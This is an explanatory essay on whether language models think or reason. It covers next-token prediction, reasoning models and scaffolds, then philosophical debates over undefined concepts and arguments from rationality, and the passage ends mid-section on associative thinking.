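# What would count as evidence that a language model thinks, and who bears the burden of proof

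## How language models produce text, and what is being asked

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text will continue. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights by working through examples, so no programmer writes the rules by hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which now do well in professional exams, write software and prove theorems. Few people who follow the field deny this, but they disagree about whether any of it involves thinking. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a field in which one researcher considers a system intelligent, another considers the same system a pattern matcher that produces fluent text, and nobody has an agreed method for deciding between them.

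The sceptical position, here called the mimicry hypothesis, is that a model appears to reason because it reproduces patterns of text, without doing any reasoning. Sceptics and their opponents both appeal to how models work, but often describe it in a sentence or two that leaves out most of the process.

### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and swaps each piece for an identifying number. The full list of tokens, the vocabulary, is fixed before training begins. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines a language model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols,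 it computes

$$p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the probability that token $x_i$ comes next given all the tokens before it, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Given the words "To be or not to", a model should put most of the probability on "be".

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises those vectors layer by layer. An operation called attention updates the vector for one token with information from the vectors of others. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The network computes its probabilities from the final vectors.

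One run of the network therefore yields a set of probabilities for a single next token. To produce a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. The software can be set to always take the most probable token, or to draw at random so that more probable tokens come up more often. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and any one sample from it. The same model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so a single striking transcript, good or bad, is weak evidence about the model.

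It is tempting to conclude that a system which writes one token at a time cannot produce anything with a long-range structure. That doesn't follow. The probability of a whole document is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to generating the full document. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would write whole proofs as often as they occur in the text it learned from. The equivalence concerns only the probabilities, which may be very hard to compute and which a real model only approximates.

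Training comes in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developers run the network over a large body of text, often trillions of words, and compare its predictions with what came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

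Developers then train the base model further on examples of requests with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Lin points out that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though people sometimes picture it as a filter added to an unchanged predictor. The weights of a released model therefore reflect a good deal more than the prediction of existing text.

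### One sum, three systems

Suppose someone asks for 47 × 36. The answer is 1,692.

Here, a plain language model is one that answers straight away. The network takes in the tokens of the question and returns probabilities for the next token, and if it answers correctly, the first token or two of "1692" are the most probable. It has to do any work on the multiplication in the few passes that produce those tokens, and a single pass can compute only a limited amount. The reader sees only the digits, which might come from a product stored in the weights, a general procedure for multiplying, or a combination of partial rules about the last digit and the rough size.

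A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before answering. For the same problem, 47 × 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 1,692, and then give the answer. It produces this text through the loop described above, so each line of working becomes part of the input for the next.

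The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the company first built a version called R1-Zero from a base model, skipping the stage of imitating human-written solutions. The model wrote attempts, and fixed rules rewarded it for a correct result (a matching answer, or code that ran properly) and for putting its working between the right markers. Checks of this kind can be very simple. In the evaluation instructions in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known one. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and switched between languages, so for the full R1 the company alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples. R1-Zero was not rewarded for sound steps as such. A model trained this way has learned to write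 whatever working tends to end in right answers, so further evidence is needed to show that the working is what it appears to be.

Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to show that a chain of thought is ordinary text, separated from the final answer by special tokens, and that the "effort" setting is a line in the instructions at the top of the input. Many current models have such a switch, and turning it on usually helps, but not always. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that on a task of building mechanical simulations, three open models improved by 5% to 9% with reasoning switched on or turned up, while models from the Qwen family could get worse. The text grew from several dozen tokens to a few thousand.

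The switch also does not divide models cleanly into two kinds. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) notes that a model told not to think can still write visible explanatory text before its answer. The paper avoids drawing conclusions about the network's hidden computation from the visible text, which seems right, since a model that prints only "1692" may have computed many intermediate steps or none.

The last of the three systems is a model inside a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries or checks. (Benchmark reports often call it a harness.) Liu describes the basic mechanism, in which the model writes a request in a set format, the scaffold recognises it and runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's input before the model continues writing. For our sum, the model writes a request to a calculator for 47*36, the calculator returns 1692, and the model writes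 a sentence with that number in it. The model has picked the right operation for the question and used the result, but the calculator did the multiplication.

Tools can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin notes that the tools changed the system but not the predictor. Developers also build scaffolds around reasoning models, and most people who use a chatbot today are using both. A claim that "the model" solved something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these systems produced the answer.

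### What "trained to predict text" leaves open

One argument is that language models learn to predict the next token, so that is all they do, so they don't reason. If this argument is sound, no further evidence is needed. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan in support of the middle step: "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does." Shanahan doesn't conclude in that passage that models don't reason. He finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has never seen.

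Millière and Buckner call the argument the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It leaves out later training, which optimises models for things other than predicting text. It also assumes that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does.

The sum also illustrates the second mistake. Imagine training text full of lines like "47 × 36 = 1692", and two networks that both predict the right-hand sides perfectly. One has stored every product it saw, while the other has acquired a procedure for multiplying. Both were trained on the same task and have a penalty of zero, but they compute different things and will behave differently on a product that wasn't in the text. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any network could store as separate facts, so a network that predicted all those products correctly would need something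 that deserves to be called a procedure. Finding out whether an actual network has one requires studying that network, because knowing that it was trained to predict text doesn't settle the question.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that language models are not "just" predictors, because a product's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues still count it as a water displacer. They say language models resemble Play-Doh because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice. This is a good reason to stop saying "just" a predictor, but a weaker reason to believe anything about the inside of the network, since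 a product can take on a new function with hardly any change in its composition.

A stronger example of theirs compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first is good at questions about pitchers and bad at questions about whisking eggs. Any explanation has to mention what each network has learned, which is also what the dispute about reasoning concerns.

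Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which selects for little more than survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective can therefore produce complicated processing, but it doesn't always do so, since evolution also produced organisms without a nervous system, such as lichen. The training task alone proves neither that a model reasons nor that it doesn't.

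### Four questions

People who argue about whether language models think are often answering different questions. One is whether a model gets right answers, which tests can settle for a given set of tasks. Another is whether it reasons, which concerns how it gets those answers. A third is whether it thinks in some wider sense than reasoning, and a fourth is whether it is conscious.

Neither "thinking" nor "reasoning" has an agreed definition, so the definitions here are a starting point. Thinking is forming and transforming contentful states to reach conclusions or solve problems. A contentful state is an internal state that is about something. For example, a state in a calculating system might stand for the number 47. Reasoning is thinking that moves from premises or evidence to a conclusion they support.

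Some philosophers require more than the working definition does. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian's condition that a reasoner must take its premises to justify its conclusion, which seems to require beliefs and some grasp of why one thing supports another. Others use a standard loose enough to include animals without language. The working definition omits Boghossian's condition because, if models turned out to have no beliefs, it would rule out reasoning in them whatever their internal processes were like, and most of the evidence is about those processes.

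The four questions can have different answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. It would give right answers without reasoning. A schoolchild who works through 47 × 36 and forgets a carry has reasoned but got the answer wrong. Millière and Buckner note that actual language models aren't Blockheads, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only so much.

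Thinking may also include more than reasoning. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) distinguishes inferential thinking from associative thinking, in which one thought brings up another without supporting it, and asks whether language models might do only the associative kind. The paper also assumes that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, so it can ask whether models think separately from the question of whether they are conscious. Millière and Buckner report a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, whereas the emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists is that current models are unlikely to be conscious. This report does not address that question, and its claims about thinking and reasoning are not claims about consciousness.

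Lin would replace the question of whether a system has a mind, and not only the question of whether it is conscious, with the question of which tasks it can reliably perform. That may be enough for someone choosing a product. But the network that stored its answers and the network that learned to multiply could get identical test scores, and only the second can be trusted with a new multiplication problem. So how a model gets its answers matters in practice even to someone who cares only about the answers.

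### When an observation counts

An observation supports the claim that a language model thinks over the mimicry hypothesis only if the observation is more likely under the first than under the second. One can put numbers on this comparison, but it is useful without them. This rule excludes a lot of what people offer as evidence.

A thinking system might write "let me check that again" before correcting itself, but so might a system that reproduces the patterns of human text, which is full of people checking things again. The phrase alone therefore supports neither side. A correct answer to 47 × 36 is little better as evidence, since products of that size are common enough in training text. The evidence is stronger if a model correctly multiplies many pairs of long numbers whose products nobody has written down before. If mimicry means retrieving stored text, this result would be very surprising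 from a mimic, and much less surprising from a model that has a way of working products out. But if a calculator in the scaffold supplied the digits, the correct answers are not evidence of whether the model can multiply.

The same rule applies to failures. Millière and Buckner mention that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still get altered versions of old trick questions wrong, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the wrong answer fits the familiar wording, it supports the mimicry hypothesis, which predicts that kind of error. But people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, and experiments have found the same bias in language models. Since humans count as reasoners despite this bias, it is poor evidence that a model doesn't reason. A failure can also have an irrelevant cause, such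 as a confusing format, just as a success can come from having seen the question before.

We can compare the two hypotheses only if their proponents state in advance what each predicts. If the mimicry hypothesis can explain anything a model might do, no result can count for or against it. The same is true of the hypothesis that models think if its supporters explain away every failure. The better sceptics do commit to a prediction. They say that models succeed by interpolation, filling in between examples similar to those in the training data, and should fail on problems far from any such example. How to measure "far" is disputed, particularly when the training data is secret, but an experiment could contradict this prediction.

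## Whether an undefined concept should be presumed real until it is replaced

Defining thinking as forming and transforming contentful states leaves much open, because philosophers dispute what gives a state its content. Some critics conclude that asking whether language models think is pointless until someone produces a better definition. One of them, writing online, invented the verb "to gablergh" and asked readers to imagine a serious article claiming that ChatGPT gablerghs. Readers would want to know what the word meant before they looked at any evidence, and the critic argues that the same standard should apply to "think".

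One reply is that people used the word "think" long before there were computers, mostly without trouble, and that it is reasonable to keep a working concept until a better one comes along. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People use "thinking" successfully, for instance to tell someone working out a chess move from someone asleep, although they can't define it.
2. People referred to many important things, and studied them, before anyone understood what those things were.
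3. So the lack of a definition is not in itself a reason to drop a concept.
4. A concept that does useful work should stay until another concept does that work better.
5. Nothing yet does the work of "thinking" better.
6. So we should keep the concept, and presume that it picks out something real.

This argument is a reconstruction from ideas that different writers have defended separately. Its conclusion has two parts, neither of which refers to language models. A person can accept one part without the other, since they can keep using a concept because it is useful without assuming that anything real corresponds to it.

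### A defence of unclear concepts

*A hermeneutic net for agency* (tsvibt, 2023), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, partly defends this position. It is about AI alignment, the problem of building AI that does what people want, and doesn't discuss whether language models think. But alignment researchers depend on words such as "wanting", "honesty" and "agent", which nobody has defined well. The essay calls such concepts pretheoretical, meaning that people use them without a theory of what they refer to. A researcher can keep using such a concept as it is, replace it with a precise one that captures part of it, or drop it.

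He thinks each choice has a drawback. Suppose a researcher hopes to make AI safe by making it honest. "Honest" is too vague to build, so the researcher trains a second system to read facts off the first one's internal activity. That is a clear research project. But the researcher originally hoped that an honest AI would reveal everything that guided its plans, and a system that reads off selected facts doesn't do that. The researcher may not notice that the precise substitute has lost the feature that made honesty attractive.

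Dropping a concept can also fail. A researcher who stops talking about what an AI "wants", but still expects it to make plans, has to explain what determines the goals it plans for. tsvibt expects that the researcher will then bring back the discarded idea in a cruder form and under another name. He doesn't claim this for every concept, and thinks alignment researchers can safely do without "anger".

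"Thinking" seems closer to "wanting" than to "anger" in this respect. Someone who talks only about task scores still needs to distinguish a network that multiplies from one that has memorized the products, and that distinction is much of what people wanted the word "reasoning" for.

However, the essay does not go so far as to presume that unclear concepts are real. Its method for analysing a concept includes asking whether one could do without it and, if not, why not. tsvibt added this question after another writer, Mateusz Bagiński, pointed out that analysing a concept may bias a person towards keeping it. But tsvibt also says that concepts are "usually touching some Things", meaning that something real is usually nearby. He expects that a single vague word may lie near several such things and need splitting into several concepts. This gives some support to keeping the concept of "thinking"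 for now, but rather less to the idea that it names one real process.

He himself uses the concept of "understanding" without being able to define it, and says he grasps it "at most pre-theoretically". When a commenter asked him to name something specific that language models would not soon do, he answered that they would not understand things deeply. He treats a valid inference or an analogy as an outward sign of understanding, so a single example of either would not impress him without more context. In a written dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski, he explained that he hopes to convey such an idea through examples, such as his own attempts to think hard about something new, or children coping with unfamiliar problems. He wants the other person to recall similar episodes and ask what was producing the results.

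Demski worried that people can keep redefining "creative" to mean whatever AI can't do yet. Anyone can misuse an undefined concept this way, including an enthusiast who counts every fluent paragraph as thought. Such misuse doesn't make the concept empty, but it gives people who rely on the concept a reason to say in advance how they would judge some cases.

### Examples without a definition

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father and claims to know that doing so is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is and rejects examples, because he wants the one feature that makes every pious act pious. In a 1966 commentary on the dialogue, the philosopher Peter Geach described what he called the Socratic fallacy, the assumption that you can't know you are using a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it, and that examples therefore don't help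 you find out what it means. Geach replied that we know many things without being able to define the words we use to state them. Scholars disagree about whether Plato's Socrates makes this mistake.

Geach's point answers the comparison with "gablergh". No one can give an example of gablerghing, but nearly everyone agrees that a person working out a chess move is thinking and that a falling stone isn't. A definition of thinking that got these cases wrong would be a bad one.

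Geach also thought that people can make no progress in a discussion if they agree on neither examples nor a criterion. If they agree on examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can apply it to a new example. The two sides in the dispute about language models agree about the chess player and the stone, so they have a starting point. But neither side can treat the language model itself as an agreed example, which is the mistake in both "Of course it thinks, just talk to it" and "Of course it doesn't, it's a program."

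In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam explained how a word can refer to something its users can't define. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes and rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750 chemists had not yet discovered that water is H₂O and could not have shown that XYZ was a different liquid. Putnam argued that an English speaker of the time who called XYZ "water" would still have been wrong, because the word already referred to whatever was the same liquid as the samples people drank and washed in on Earth.

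If the word "thinking" works like "water", it refers to whatever process occurs in the familiar human cases, and people can investigate that process without defining it first. A language model that talks like a thinker might then lack the process, just as XYZ resembles water but is a different substance, or it might share the process even if it is built very differently from a human.

The comparison has two weak points, both of which Putnam discussed in the case of substances. One is the phrase "the same". Samples resemble each other in many ways, and Putnam held that which resemblances matter depends partly on our interests. Language models don't think if thinking requires living cells, but they might if it requires only the right organisation of processing. All undisputed thinkers have both properties, so we can't use them to tell which one to look for.

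A word may also turn out to cover more than one thing. People used "jade" for two minerals that look alike, jadeite and nephrite. "Thinking" might likewise cover several processes that occur together in people but could occur separately elsewhere. A system could then have some of them and lack others, and a plain yes or no to whether it thinks would be misleading.

### Temperature before there was a theory of heat

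Temperature may be the best historical support for keeping an undefined concept. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People could tell hot from cold long before they had instruments. Early experimenters built thermoscopes, tubes in which air or liquid visibly expanded as it warmed. A thermoscope has no scale, so it can only show that one thing is hotter than another. Experimenters had reason to trust it at first because it mostly agreed with what they felt with their hands. Later they trusted it over their hands. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, while a thermoscope gives a single reading.

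Thermometer makers needed fixed points for a numerical scale, but boiling water proved unreliable because its temperature varied with the vessel and the amount of air dissolved in it. In the 1770s a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the temperature of the steam instead.

Measuring temperatures between the fixed points was harder. A mercury thermometer marks off equal amounts of expansion, which correspond to equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking that seems to require a thermometer that is already correct. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling disagree in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't rely on any theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures one definite quantity, all thermometers of that type should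 agree under the same conditions. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, because different kinds of glass expand differently, while air thermometers did much better. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to work out a scale based on the new science of thermodynamics. The scale gave temperature a theoretical definition, and air thermometers turned out to follow it closely.

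If the early experimenters had refused to discuss temperature until somebody defined it, they could not have done the work that led to a definition. This is good evidence for keeping an undefined concept in use. But people had reason to believe that temperature was a single real quantity because different instruments came to agree, and that agreement was not guaranteed. The experimenters needed to keep using the concept long enough to check for agreement, but they didn't need to presume that the quantity was real.

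The American physicist Percy Bridgman wanted a much stricter rule. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means no more than the set of operations we use to apply it. Laying a ruler along a field and surveying it with light are different operations, so strictly they define two concepts of length, even if the numbers match. Temperature measured with a mercury thermometer and temperature measured with an air thermometer are then two concepts as well, which makes it hard to say what Regnault was doing when he asked which thermometer was better.

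The rule has an even worse result when applied to thinking. Suppose we define thinking as scoring above 80% on some exam. A model that has memorised the answers then thinks, by definition. Nobody can object that the exam was a poor test, because that objection requires a concept of thinking that goes beyond the exam.

These objections still allow the weaker demand that people who use a concept say what observations would bear on whether it applies. The LessWrong writer is impatient with requests for concrete predictions when people use them to avoid engaging with an unclear idea. But he also listed some things he expected language models not to do soon, which makes his view much easier to assess.

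### Phlogiston, vital force and beliefs

Defenders of unclear concepts naturally choose examples that turned out well, but eighteenth-century chemists also had phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. It explained why charcoal leaves little ash (it was nearly all phlogiston), why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air could absorb only so much phlogiston), and why heating a metal ore with charcoal produces metal (the charcoal returned the phlogiston that the ore had lost). One problem was that metals gain weight when they turn to powder in a fire, although on this theory they should be losing phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by saying that the metal combines with a part of the air, which he named oxygen, and within a few decades most chemists had given up phlogiston.

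A chemist in 1750 who kept using the concept because nothing better was available would have been acting sensibly. A chemist who concluded that phlogiston was therefore real would have been wrong. The example supports the advice to keep a useful concept until a better one replaces it, and counts against presuming that the concept refers to something. It also shows a gap in the historical premise. A list of things that people referred to before they understood them contains only successes, since phlogiston could never have been on it. To learn how often an undefined but useful concept turns out to be real, we would have to count the failures too, and it is not obvious how to draw up that list. (Even phlogiston has a defender in Chang, who has argued in later work that chemists abandoned it too early. He means that it was still useful for research.)

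Chemists dropped phlogiston but kept combustion. Biologists gave up vital force, the special power that was supposed to distinguish living matter from dead, but kept the concept of life. In both cases the concept that survived named what people were trying to explain, while the abandoned one named a cause they had proposed. "Thinking" seems to be partly both kinds of concept. When we say that a chess player is thinking, we describe something familiar that people do, and no theory is likely to show that nobody has ever done it. But we also suggest that an inner process lies behind the move, and a theory could show that the process is very different from what we imagined.

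Paul Churchland defended this second possibility in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). He argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of what goes on inside people, and a poor one. He thought it explained little about sleep, mental illness or how memory works, had hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks, and fit badly with what neuroscientists were finding. He expected a mature neuroscience to replace it, as oxygen chemistry replaced phlogiston theory.

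The usual answer is that this "theory" works well. If a friend says that she believes the train leaves at noon and wants to catch it, you can predict where she will be at noon, which no brain scan will tell you. Psychologists have so far tended to refine everyday concepts more than discard them. For example, they have divided memory into kinds that brain damage can affect separately. Churchland's replacement has not arrived, so the rule of keeping a concept until there is a better one still favours "belief" and "thinking". But he has given a reason to doubt that these concepts describe the inner process correctly.

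His argument also does little to help someone who says that people think and language models don't, because if there are no beliefs, people don't have them either. Such a sceptic needs "thinking" to apply to people, so has as much reason as anyone else to keep the concept.

### Replacing the question, or setting it aside

A concept can be replaced without being shown to refer to nothing. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. It can be less similar to the old concept if that makes it more fruitful. In one of Carnap's examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a narrower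 one that excludes them, because the animals that fit the narrower concept have far more in common. In another, the exact concept of temperature replaced "warm" and "warmer".

Carnap held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory but not, strictly speaking, true or false. The working definition of thinking is best judged by how satisfactory it is. It is fairly close to ordinary use and directs attention to a model's internal processes, which researchers can study, but it is not very exact, because "contentful" also needs explaining. tsvibt regards this as normal, because trying to improve one concept raises questions about related concepts. He doubts that any privileged set of basic concepts exists where the questioning has to end.

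"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Alan Turing, 1950) departs further from ordinary use. Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" and declined to answer it by defining the words, since a definition based on common usage would turn the matter into something like an opinion poll. He considered the question too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

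Turing offered the game as a different question that is easier to answer, though people often describe it as a definition of thinking. It has some of Carnap's virtues, since it is fairly exact and simple to state, but it is weak on similarity to the original. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine could lose because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very unlike what a person does. He set this aside because it would not matter if a machine played well. But Blockhead, Ned Block's lookup machine, could win without thinking, so the game can't replace "reasoning".

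In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models", David Chalmers suggests a way to postpone the question. Roughly, a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has it. One can extend this to "quasi-thinking". Suppose researchers train a model on invented documents about a city that doesn't exist, and it then answers questions and plans journeys as though the city were real. They can report that the model quasi-believes the city exists, and study how firmly it does so, without first settling what belief is.

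This convention is useful, particularly in discussions that would otherwise stall on whether a model can "really" believe anything. But it works only because quasi-thinking requires so little that Block's machine does it too. A sceptic and an enthusiast can agree that today's chatbots quasi-think without resolving any of their earlier disagreements, so evidence of quasi-thinking doesn't support either side. Anyone who wants to know whether a system that quasi-thinks also thinks still needs the concept of thinking.

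### Whether language models fall under the concept

Believing that a concept refers to something real doesn't tell you where it applies. People in 1850 could agree that temperature was real and still not know, from their everyday experience of hot and cold, whether a single molecule had one. Physicists later answered the question with statistical mechanics, which treats temperature as a property of large collections of particles, so a single molecule ordinarily has none.

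The writer who defends unclear concepts also denies that language models do what matters most in thinking. His essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that when we read what someone wrote, we want to engage with the mind behind the words, and that text from the models of 2025 has no such mind behind it. He argues that no one is investigating, puzzling over contradictions, correcting mistakes as new information comes in, or standing by the claims under questioning. Part of this concerns accountability more than thought, and he says that presenting a model's text as one's own would be similarly bad even if models were minds. The rest depends on which system is meant, since a model in a scaffold can run a program, get a result that contradicts its answer, and write a new answer.

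A reader objected in the comments that talking to a language model seems to contradict the essay, and expected the author to rely on an idiosyncratic meaning of "thought". The author replied that he had no strong reason to deny that models have the mental states people use for grammar, for choosing between near-synonyms, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. He thinks they lack "distal" states, which matter more to him. He also rejected the word "idiosyncratic", saying that "insufficiently concrete" is a different complaint and applies to plenty of important things.

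He has a point, but the rest of the conversation shows that an undefined term can cause misunderstanding. Another commenter took "distal" to mean "about the outside world" and was puzzled, since a state about Baghdad already seems to fit that description. The author explained that he meant the deeper processes that create concepts, which he considers necessary for original science. The commenter then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed, mainly about how much such abilities would improve as models grew. They resolved the confusion without a definition, by explaining what each had in mind and mentioning cases such as a model struggling to play Pokémon.

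The author's position also resembles the case of jade. He grants that language models have some of the states involved in human thinking but denies that they have others. The argument for keeping the concept is equally consistent with his position and with the view that the states he grants are enough for thinking.

To decide the disputed case, one has to extract a criterion from the agreed cases and apply it. tsvibt recommends collecting clear examples of a concept, clear counterexamples, near misses, and cases where it is uncertain whether the question makes sense. For thinking, the chess player is a clear example and the stone a clear counterexample. Block's machine, a lookup table, is a near miss, and so perhaps is a child who recites "seven eights are fifty-six" without working anything out. More than one criterion fits these cases. Boghossian's condition, that a reasoner must take its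 premises to justify its conclusion, and the looser working definition both include the chess player and exclude the stone and Block's machine. But they could lead to opposite conclusions about a language model that works out 47 × 36 correctly but has no beliefs about why its steps support the answer.

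## Arguments from the nature of thinking

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that language models don't think because they lack something every thinker must have. They have proposed that a thinker must respond well to evidence, follow logic, or mean something by its words. If such an argument succeeds, most experiments are unnecessary, because a model could pass any test and still not think.

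These arguments usually rely on a description of how models work, for example that they draw the next token from a probability distribution. Human brains can also be described at a low level, as neurons that each fire or stay silent depending on the signals they receive. That description doesn't mention beliefs, evidence or logic, but people still think. So if an argument about language models, reworded to be about neurons, would show that people don't think either, something is wrong with the argument.

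### Whether a thinker must respond well to evidence

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, present what they call an argument from rationality:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion that ChatGPT does not think follows from the premises, because if it did think, it would have to be both rational and not rational. In *How LLMs Might Think*, a reply to the argument, Joseph Gottlieb, Ethan Kemp and Matthew Trager explain its terms. A thinker is rational if it usually makes correct inferences. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail, or at least confirm, the belief it arrives at.

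Stoljar and Zhang claim that thinkers are rational by and large, not as a matter of logical necessity. This allows for the many errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. To support the claim, they imagine someone whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to assume that this person isn't a thinker than to assume that they are a thinker who is "in this egregious sense irrational".

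Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT would not be rational because of its evidence, which they take to be about text, namely which tokens tend to follow which. On their account, when ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France, it starts from the fact that "Paris" often comes after "the capital of France is", and so draws a conclusion about a city from a fact about a word. Philosophers call this confusing use and mention, or confusing a word with the thing it names. Stoljar and Zhang also consider the possibility that ChatGPT's conclusions are about words too, such as that "Paris" is the likely next token. Its inferences might then be correct, but it would only be reasoning about tokens.

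However, facts about words can be good evidence about the world. A visitor who finds "Paris" printed next to "capital of France" in every atlas in a library has an excellent reason to believe that Paris is the capital. The visitor also needs a background belief, perhaps that atlases are mostly accurate, and a sceptic could deny that ChatGPT has such a belief. But then the argument depends on which beliefs ChatGPT has, which we can't determine from the fact that it takes in tokens.

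The comparison with neurons is also a problem for the argument. Your brain receives only electrical pulses from your eyes, but when you look out of the window and conclude that it is raining, we don't say that you inferred the weather from facts about pulses. We say that you saw the rain, and that the pulses are how the information got in. A defender of the argument can answer that rain causes the pulses fairly directly, whereas a model's tokens come from people who wrote about rain. That is a real difference, but most of what anyone knows about ancient Rome also came through other people's writing. Whether a model's internal states are about France or only about the word "France" is a further question, and some of the evidence comes from inside the network.

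Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue against the other premise, that a thinker must be rational. An irrational person makes incorrect inferences, but these are still inferences. Making inferences is thinking, so an irrational ChatGPT would be a thinker. They point out that a teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Similarly, someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick.

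They check this against three accounts of inference:

- On Boghossian's account, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, which people can do mistakenly.
- On another account, an inference follows a formal rule that is built into the mind. The rule could be a bad one, such as "if it rained, the lawn is wet; the lawn is wet; so it rained".
- On Buckner's account, inference can be as simple as judging that a new case resembles familiar ones. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes when the giraffes are stuck in deep sand. A lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand gets kicked, but she has made an inference.

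This is convincing about individual mistakes, but less so about a creature that never gets anything right, which is the case Stoljar and Zhang describe. A teacher who sees one wrong sum will think the pupil added badly. If the answers on sheet after sheet bore no relation to the numbers, the teacher would begin to doubt that the pupil was adding at all. Perhaps we can recognise a bad inference only in someone who also makes some good ones.

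But "some good ones" is a much weaker requirement than "correct in most cases". A creature whose inferences were correct a third of the time would fail Stoljar and Zhang's definition of rationality, although it would sometimes be responding to evidence. So their argument works only if ChatGPT's evidence almost never supports its conclusions, which depends on the doubtful claim that all its evidence is about tokens.

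### Thinking by association

Standards of good and bad reasoning don't apply to a stone, so it is arational rather than irrational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue that a mind could be arational too, if all its thinking were associative, as when the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France because the two have often occurred together. They propose that if language models think at all, they think only in this way.

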